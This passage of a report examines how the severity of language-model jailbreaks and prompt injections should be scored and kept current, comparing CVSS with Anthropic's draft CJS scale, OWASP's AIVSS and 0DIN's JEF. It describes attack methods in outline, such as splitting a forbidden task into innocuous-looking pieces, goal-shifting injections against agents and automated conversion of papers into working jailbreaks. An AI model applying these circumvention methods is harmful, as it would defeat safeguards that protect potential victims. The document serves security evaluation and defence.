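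The temporal metrics cannot represent growing harm, because their weights never exceed 1. The only remedy is to give the technique a new base score, or a new harm rating, for each new model. That takes work, but the greater danger is that nobody does it and the old rating carries over, so that a vendor still treats a technique as minor because it was rated minor in 2024, when it may no longer be.

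### What the score applies to

A CVE record for ordinary software lists the affected versions, such as everything before 2.1, and anyone can check which version they have. Hosted models don't reliably have an equivalent.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine use dated or numbered version names, but developers can often request a general name instead. Only two companies publish which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

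Even an exact version name identifies only the model, not the protections around it. Fable 5 had the same name in June, when Amazon's technique worked, and in July, when a new classifier blocked nearly every attempt. The same model can also have different protections on different services. For instance, Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

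None of the nine companies offers a way to verify that the system answering a request is the one described in its published safety tests, so outsiders have to trust the vendor. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to offering one. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents, so a tester who records the hash can return to exactly the same deployment later.

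Until others do something similar, a score for a hosted model should name the technique, the model version, the service used for the test and the date. The date is essential because it is often the only way to tell two configurations of the same version apart.

The score should also include the grader's name, because otherwise a change of grader may look like a change in the model. For the translation technique, Nguyen and colleagues found a gap between graders far bigger than the effect of any update in the 2023 studies. The first version of Mitra's study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made replayed attacks look 6 to 16 times as effective as in the corrected version. Old attacks seemed to carry over widely between generations in the first version, but hardly at all in the corrected one.

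### Retesting and expiry

A dated score becomes less reliable with age, so it needs either a new test or an expiry date. The obvious time to retest is when the system changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger:

- A marked change in what the model can do, or in how often it refuses a fixed set of harmful requests, would require a full new evaluation.
- A measurable drift in its answers to a large set of ordinary prompts would require updated documentation.
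- A change to a component around the model, such as a classifier or system prompt, would require the vendor to disclose it within a fixed period.

The third trigger is the most useful for scoring jailbreaks because fixes often consist of such components and can disappear with them. But it relies on vendors to report their own changes, and only two of the nine companies currently flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

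Outsiders can detect some changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and a lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something has changed. The researchers found 37 likely changes. Hourly checks of one service would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a set of test questions.

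Only 23% of the services reachable in the study on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, report the probabilities the method needs. The method would also probably miss a new safety classifier, since a separate classifier doesn't alter the main model's probabilities and wouldn't be expected to block the letter "x". A detected change is therefore a good reason to retest early, but the lack of one is a poor reason to wait.

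Their data also give a rough idea of how long a score might stay valid. Services hosted by Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year on average, and those hosted by Chutes changed 0.8 times. If changes happen at random, the chance that a service has changed within 90 days of being scored is 42% at the first rate and 18% at the second. Ninety days therefore seems a reasonable maximum age for a hosted model's score, with earlier expiry if the vendor announces a change. A score for a downloaded copy of an open-weight model doesn't need to expire in this way, because the copy stays the same, though attackers may still find better ways to use the technique.

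Retesting the jailbreaks costs much more than checking for changes. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 replays, so a vendor with 100 known techniques and five versions in use would need 149,500 conversations for each round, plus people to check a sample of the results. A large AI company can afford this, but most of its customers can't. Franco dropped one of the four attack families from the Fable 5.1 tests because of the cost, and so couldn't say whether that family had become more effective too.

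Retests also need new wordings, which is why Timm and colleagues rewrote the public techniques they used. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes an automated system that turns published papers into working attacks, the strongest of which succeeded more than 90% of the time on eight of ten models. Vendors could use such a system to keep their tests current, since a fixed set of old attacks will miss newer methods.

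Independent testers also face a legal obstacle. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, and Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing. A public notice that an old technique works again is useful to customers but more useful to attackers, so testers should tell the vendor first and give it a short time to respond before publishing.

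When a score expires, the cautious choice is to set the remediation level to undefined, which removes the reduction for a fix. This gives the vendor only a weak reason to retest, because a jailbreak with a base score of 6.5 would rise only from 6.2 to 6.5 when its Official Fix rating expired. The date and success rate of the last test would be more useful to customers.

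## Scales built for AI systems, and how they treat time

An old jailbreak can become more dangerous as models improve, or less dangerous once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The CVSS temporal metrics can't record either change. Anthropic tried to account for both in Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale it published in July 2026.

Anthropic is developing CJS with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations a less restricted model for defensive security work. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

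### How CJS works

A scorer rates each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
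| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A technique that produces an expert-level exploit after two weeks of adjusting prompts would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

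The scorer starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, or "informational", no matter how public or easy the technique is. FIRST's rule for flaws with no impact works the same way. If capability gain is not zero, the scorer adds the four scores, and the total determines the level, from CJS-1 (low) through CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

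*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

A scorer may use judgement to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it: the technique has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; no near-term mitigation exists; or the technique can be combined with other open findings to do much more damage.

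The first of these reasons compensates for a weakness in adding scores. A narrow, unreliable and secret technique gets few points on three of the axes, even if someone has just used it to break into half the world's web servers.

### Publication, fixes and doubt

FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw. Anthropic makes this assumption only when scoring ease of weaponization, and separately scores discoverability, which is how an attacker would get the technique. This separation is useful for private reports. Suppose a vendor privately receives two working prompts, one that almost anyone might think of and one that took a specialist three months. CVSS 3.1 rates exploit maturity as Unproven for both, because neither is available to attackers. For discoverability, the first scores near the maximum and the second scores 0. Mitchell reports an intermediate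 level for techniques that a standard red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) could find.

A vendor can keep the discoverability score down by persuading researchers to stay quiet, and it can't be certain that nobody else has found the same technique. None of the four axes distinguishes a public prompt that nobody uses from one that criminals use daily, a distinction CVSS 4.0 makes with the value Attacked. Anthropic does mention active use when it describes the worst class of jailbreak, one that is helping to devastate power grids or banks, and promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately in such a case.

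The lack of a near-term mitigation can raise the level, but Anthropic gives no reduction for shipping one. A scorer could get a reduction indirectly by rating the technique again on the repaired model. If the technique now takes hundreds of retries, ease of weaponization falls. If it no longer produces anything useful, capability gain is zero and the finding becomes CJS-0. Anthropic doesn't say whether scorers should do this. The rule against lowering a level could be read as forbidding it, but is probably meant to stop people from overriding the calculation, not from repeating it with new facts.

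An exponential scale would suit fixes well. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, a fix that made successful attacks 100 times rarer would lower the severity by almost three levels, since 5³ is 125. The 5% reduction in CVSS is far too small to represent such a drop. Persistent attackers would undo part of the benefit by retrying, so a three-level reduction would be too large for a technique that people can automate.

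CJS has no counterpart to report confidence. Output quality affects capability gain, but doubt about whether the technique works doesn't affect any axis. Anthropic instead treats confirmation as a step before the response, promising its fastest mitigations "upon confirmation of severity". This seems better than the CVSS approach, which lets a vendor lower a score by doubting the report.

### A baseline that moves

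Anthropic illustrates the effect of time with Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw. If a jailbroken model had discovered Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

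CVSS treats the passage of time almost the opposite way from CJS. Widely available attack tools keep exploit maturity at its highest value in CVSS but reduce the capability gain to nothing in CJS. Log4Shell, for example, has a CVSS Base Score of 10.0, and its Temporal Score is still 9.5 with mature exploits, an official fix and a confirmed report.

These results are consistent because CVSS scores the flaw in Log4j, while CJS scores the jailbreak that helps somebody find it. But they mean that publicity can raise or lower a CJS level. Discoverability rises if the jailbreak prompt becomes public, while capability gain falls, possibly to zero, if the knowledge that the prompt extracts becomes public.

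The baseline can move quickly in cybersecurity. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. Anthropic applies the same idea in its safeguards. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but regards finding the rest as low-risk. When other models catch up, a request can move from the forbidden category to the low-risk one, and a prompt that unlocks it is then a minor jailbreak at most.

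Test results for newer Claude models suggest that this process is uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares models with their safeguards off. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5. In a test of writing exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5.

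Opus 5 is generally available, and Anthropic lets people use it to find vulnerabilities in source code. A jailbreak of Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1, would give an attacker hardly anything new if it unlocked only that ability, but a lot if it unlocked exploit writing. So jailbreaks of one vendor's models can need different baselines for different tasks, and somebody has to keep those baselines up to date.

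### The Amazon report on this scale

The finding that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 is an obvious test case. When Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

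If that is right, the jailbreak provided no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0 (informational), even though it caused the US government to impose export controls on an AI model for the first time.

Many people would have disputed that level. On 26 June the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the exact severity "remains contested". It noted that Anthropic had described the finding only as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

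Anthropic's comparison is decent evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. If the flaws were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, and the comparison wouldn't show what the technique could have extracted from Fable 5 on a harder codebase. A better test would be to run the jailbroken model and the comparison models on fresh code and see whether the jailbroken model found anything the others missed. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to its Mythos-class model, which is the right claim to make, but the published comparison covers only what Amazon tried.

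### What counts as already available

Because CJS stops scoring when capability gain is zero, the baseline is the most important judgement in it. For a public, easy and broad technique, a disagreement over whether capability gain is 0 or 1 can decide whether the jailbreak is rated informational or serious.

Anthropic compares a jailbreak with tools that attackers can already use, such as scanners, public exploit frameworks and other AI models. It's unclear whether this includes capabilities that those other models have only when jailbroken. Suppose three companies release equally capable models, and each has a jailbreak that unlocks the same exploit writing. If jailbroken models count as available tools, each company can cite the other two models and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0. All three would then have a reason to leave their jailbreaks unfixed, even though together they have given attackers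 a new capability.

A reasonable defence of this is that if one company fixes its jailbreak and the others don't, attackers switch models, so the fix achieves little. That may be a good reason for one vendor to order its queue this way, but not for a government that could ask all three companies to act. Limiting the baseline to what people can do without another jailbreak would mostly solve the problem.

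The choice of comparison models also matters because five of the eight that Anthropic named in the exploit test were its own. When a vendor releases a model with looser safeguards, it adds to what is widely available and so lowers the level of later jailbreaks of its stricter models, even if the vendor is acting in good faith.

It is also unclear whose capabilities should count. Anthropic's description of capability gain stresses help that is useful to experts, not only novices. A jailbreak that let thousands of beginners do what experts already can might get a low score, even though beginners far outnumber experts and may have been held back only by a lack of skill. Mitchell reports that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task requires, which would cover some of these cases.

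### Who does the grading

Resilient Cyber argues that companies shouldn't own the scale used to judge their own models, and compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scoring systems. It favours moving the work to an organisation such as OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI, and describes a separate scale for each AI company as the worst outcome. Its author discloses being a founding member of OWASP's competing project, but the concern is reasonable.

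Vendors also supply most CVSS scores, and they aren't always lenient with their own products. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 1.8 points higher than the NVD did. CVSS differs in that FIRST owns the formula, and anyone can use a published vector string to dispute a particular value.

Anthropic has partly answered the objection. It accepts that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but argues that a common way to communicate approximate severity is still worth having. It has also invited other companies to join and promised to let the government test new safeguards. Because judgement can only raise a level, a vendor can't use it to make a jailbreak seem less severe. But a vendor can still score the axes in its own favour, and a single zero for capability gain is enough to decide the result.

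Publishing the axis scores and the comparison behind them would help more, but Anthropic hasn't done so where it has used the scale. The system card for Fable 5.1 repeats the four axes and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. It doesn't give CJS levels for the weaker jailbreaks that testers found, so readers can't tell whether the worst of them was low or high.

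Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible breaks. According to Anthropic, one involved only permitted work. In the other ten, the testers split a forbidden task into pieces that looked defensive or educational and never gave Fable 5.1 the whole task. Four of those sessions led to a working exploit, each time with a less capable second model supplying the critical steps.

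These breaks would score low on CJS for breadth, because each approach was specific to its task, and for ease of weaponization, because the testers had to do so much by hand. Capability gain is harder to judge. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results unaided, which would make all ten breaks CJS-0, but it presents this as an expectation, whereas it ran the comparison for the Amazon report.

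### Only cyber harm

CJS doesn't cover biological weapons, self-harm or harassment, and Anthropic puts fraud without malware outside the scope of the classifiers that CJS accompanies. These exclusions include much of what jailbreaks are used for, including the subjects in which Franco found Fable 5.1 weakest.

Most of the scale could be adapted to other fields, since breadth, ease and discoverability have fairly direct equivalents there, but capability gain would need rewriting for biology. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical risk is whether a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while capability gain in CJS gives less weight to novices. The baseline may also change differently in biology, which has no equivalent of a software update that makes everybody immune once a method becomes common knowledge.

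Resilient Cyber also complains that CJS ignores where the model is deployed, which matters most when the model can send email, move money or delete files.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP designed its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for deployments of AI agents. Version 0.8 starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 Base Score and adds to it according to how much freedom the agent has.

The scorer rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether it can act without human approval, which tools it can use, whether it remembers past sessions, how unpredictable it is and whether it can modify itself. The sum of these ratings goes into two formulas:

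Uplift = (10 − Base Score) × (sum of ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (Base Score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift adds part of the difference between the Base Score and 10. If the agent has the maximum rating on every feature and attackers already exploit the flaw, the uplift adds the whole difference, and the score before mitigation is 10.

Both remaining terms can change over time. The threat multiplier uses the exploit maturity values from CVSS 4.0, which are 1.00 for Attacked, 0.97 for Proof of Concept and 0.50 for Unreported. The mitigation factor is 1.00 if mitigations are absent or weak, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. OWASP has in effect restored something like remediation level, which FIRST dropped from version 4.0, and given it more than six times its earlier effect.

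One of OWASP's examples is a prompt injection that gradually shifts the goals of a long-running assistant, so that it gives inaccurate answers. The Base Score is only 2.1, but the scores for the assistant's features add up to 6.5. With a public proof of concept, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1. In another example, an attacker makes an agent misuse code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The Base Score is 9.4, and the feature scores add up to 9.0. The table shows OWASP's score for each example in the second row, and the formula's results in other circumstances.

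| Circumstances | Shifted goals (base 2.1) | Misused tools (base 9.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported, no mitigation | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| Proof of concept, no mitigation | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| Attacked, no mitigation | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| Proof of concept, partial mitigation | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Proof of concept, strong mitigation | 4.7 | 6.6 |

Exploit maturity matters only when the Base Score is low, because the threat multiplier affects only the uplift. The multiplier is almost the same for a proof of concept as for an actual attack. OWASP kept the gap small deliberately because attacks on agents are often plain language that needs no compiling, and attackers can use AI to turn a description into a working exploit. That reasoning fits jailbreaks and simple injections well, but it fits less well with Google's finding that criminals had made no significant use of published data-stealing prompts months after they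 came out.

The mitigation factor is a clear improvement on remediation level because it doesn't depend on who made the fix or whether they meant it to last. To count as strong, a mitigation has to be effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions. A classifier that still lets 1% of attempts through would probably count as partial, while closing the path an assistant could use to send data to a stranger would count as strong. A scorer who can't show that a mitigation works has to use 1.00.

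Even so, no fix can lower a score by more than 33%. EchoLeak, for example, would have a Base Score of 8.7 in CVSS 4.0 on the NVD's reading. If Copilot's features add up to 5, its AIVSS score is 9.3 with a public proof of concept and 6.3 after a strong fix, a much bigger drop than CVSS 3.1 allows.

OWASP sets the floor at 0.67 because it thinks no mitigation can anticipate everything an unpredictable agent might do, and it calls the number provisional. This view has some theoretical support. Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who sits on the AIVSS review board, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But the proof can't show that two-thirds of the risk always remains, and because it concerns guardrails that judge prompts, it has little bearing on a tool that the operator has removed.

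AIVSS scores also bunch at the top of the scale. OWASP works through ten examples, all with a proof of concept and no mitigation. Three are critical under CVSS, but seven are critical under AIVSS, and no AIVSS score is below high. OWASP warns users to go by the severity band and not to treat 9.7 as meaningfully worse than 9.4. This is sound advice, but it leaves little to rank by when most findings share a band. Real scores would presumably spread out more as people recorded mitigations.

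Unlike CVSS, AIVSS can give a nonzero score to a jailbreak with no security impact. When the Base Score is 0, the uplift is the sum of the features times the threat multiplier. A plain chatbot whose features add up to 2 would get 1.9 for a publicly known jailbreak, and a powerful agent whose features add up to 9 would get 8.7. These scores reflect the agent's powers, not the danger of the output, so a jailbreak for weapons advice would score the same as one for rude poems on the same system. AIVSS is really a scale for prompt injections and hijacked agents, which make up most of OWASP's own examples.

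### 0DIN's score for techniques

Mozilla's 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, needed a scale that did look at the output. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* scores a technique from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and forbidden subjects that the technique works on, so each runs from 0 to 1. Fidelity is the average quality of the answers, scored on the same scale.

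In 0DIN's example, a technique works on three of five vendors' systems, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and the answers average 80% for quality. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

JEF covers harms that CJS leaves out. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* lists seven test modules covering illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, misuse of gene editing, and copyrighted text. For most subjects, an automated check looks for particular facts that a useful answer would contain. For copyright, it measures how closely the output matches the opening chapter of a Harry Potter book.

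But the formula treats all subjects alike. Reproducing Harry Potter word for word adds as much to the score as accurate instructions for a nerve agent. The formula also has no baseline, so an answer that anybody could find in a library can score as highly as one available nowhere else. 0DIN and Anthropic use less secure models in almost opposite ways. Anthropic cites them as evidence that a jailbreak gives attackers little, whereas 0DIN won't count a technique unless it affects at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, which 0DIN considers too willing to break the rules already.

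The JEF formula has no term for publication, fixes or doubt. Yet it may track fixes better than any scale that has such terms, because its score comes from tests that anyone can repeat. If one of the three vendors in 0DIN's example blocked the technique on two of its models and nothing else changed, the technique would affect two of five vendors and five of ten models, and the score would fall to 6.15. If all three vendors blocked it completely, no test would succeed and the score would be 0. Neither the CVSS temporal metrics nor the AIVSS mitigation factor can produce a score of 0 for a flaw with a Base Score above zero.

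The score falls only if somebody reruns the tests. It can also change when the technique and the defences haven't. 0DIN has published the formula with a cap of 31 models and with a cap of 45. If 0DIN tests every model up to the cap, a technique that works on 20 models gets a share of 65% with the first cap and 44% with the second, which lowers its score by about 0.3 points. A JEF score therefore needs a date and a list of models beside it, much like a jailbreak score based on CVSS.

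The larger limitation is that a JEF score describes a technique across the whole market. This helps a bounty programme decide what a technique is worth, but it doesn't help a company that uses one model find out whether that model is still vulnerable.

### Extending CVSS or replacing it

People who want to keep CVSS can add metrics to it through the CVSS Extensions Framework. FIRST introduced the framework in version 3.1 so that fields such as privacy, safety, healthcare and the car industry could score factors the standard leaves out. An extension for hospital equipment, for instance, could add a metric for harm to patients without changing the Base Score.

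For prompt injection, an extension of CVSS looks like the better choice. An injection that steals data already has a sensible Base Score, and companies have software that reads CVSS vectors to prioritize work. An extension could record the residual success rate, the number of attempts used to measure it, the version tested and the date. EchoLeak would keep its 9.3, and customers could also see whether the attack still worked. AIVSS is similar in that it builds on the Base Score without changing it, although OWASP cautions that the result isn't comparable with a CVSS score.

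An extension helps much less with a jailbreak that yields only dangerous text. The jailbreak's official score would remain 0, and all the information about it would be in the added metrics. Software that sorts by CVSS score would put it at the bottom of the list, below a flaw that reveals only trivial details about a server. A separate scale such as CJS avoids this problem, but its proponents would have to persuade vendors, governments and toolmakers to adopt it.

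The amount of work needed to score a jailbreak also matters, whichever route people take. An AIVSS score requires 23 choices: eleven for the CVSS 4.0 Base Score, ten for the agent's features, and one each for threat and mitigation. CJS requires four, though the first may involve testing several other models. Most vendors publish only the base metrics of CVSS, even though the temporal group adds just three, and Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't do the extra work of adding their own context to a jailbreak score either. A metric for fixes is more likely to stay in use if the vendor can fill it in from tests it already runs.
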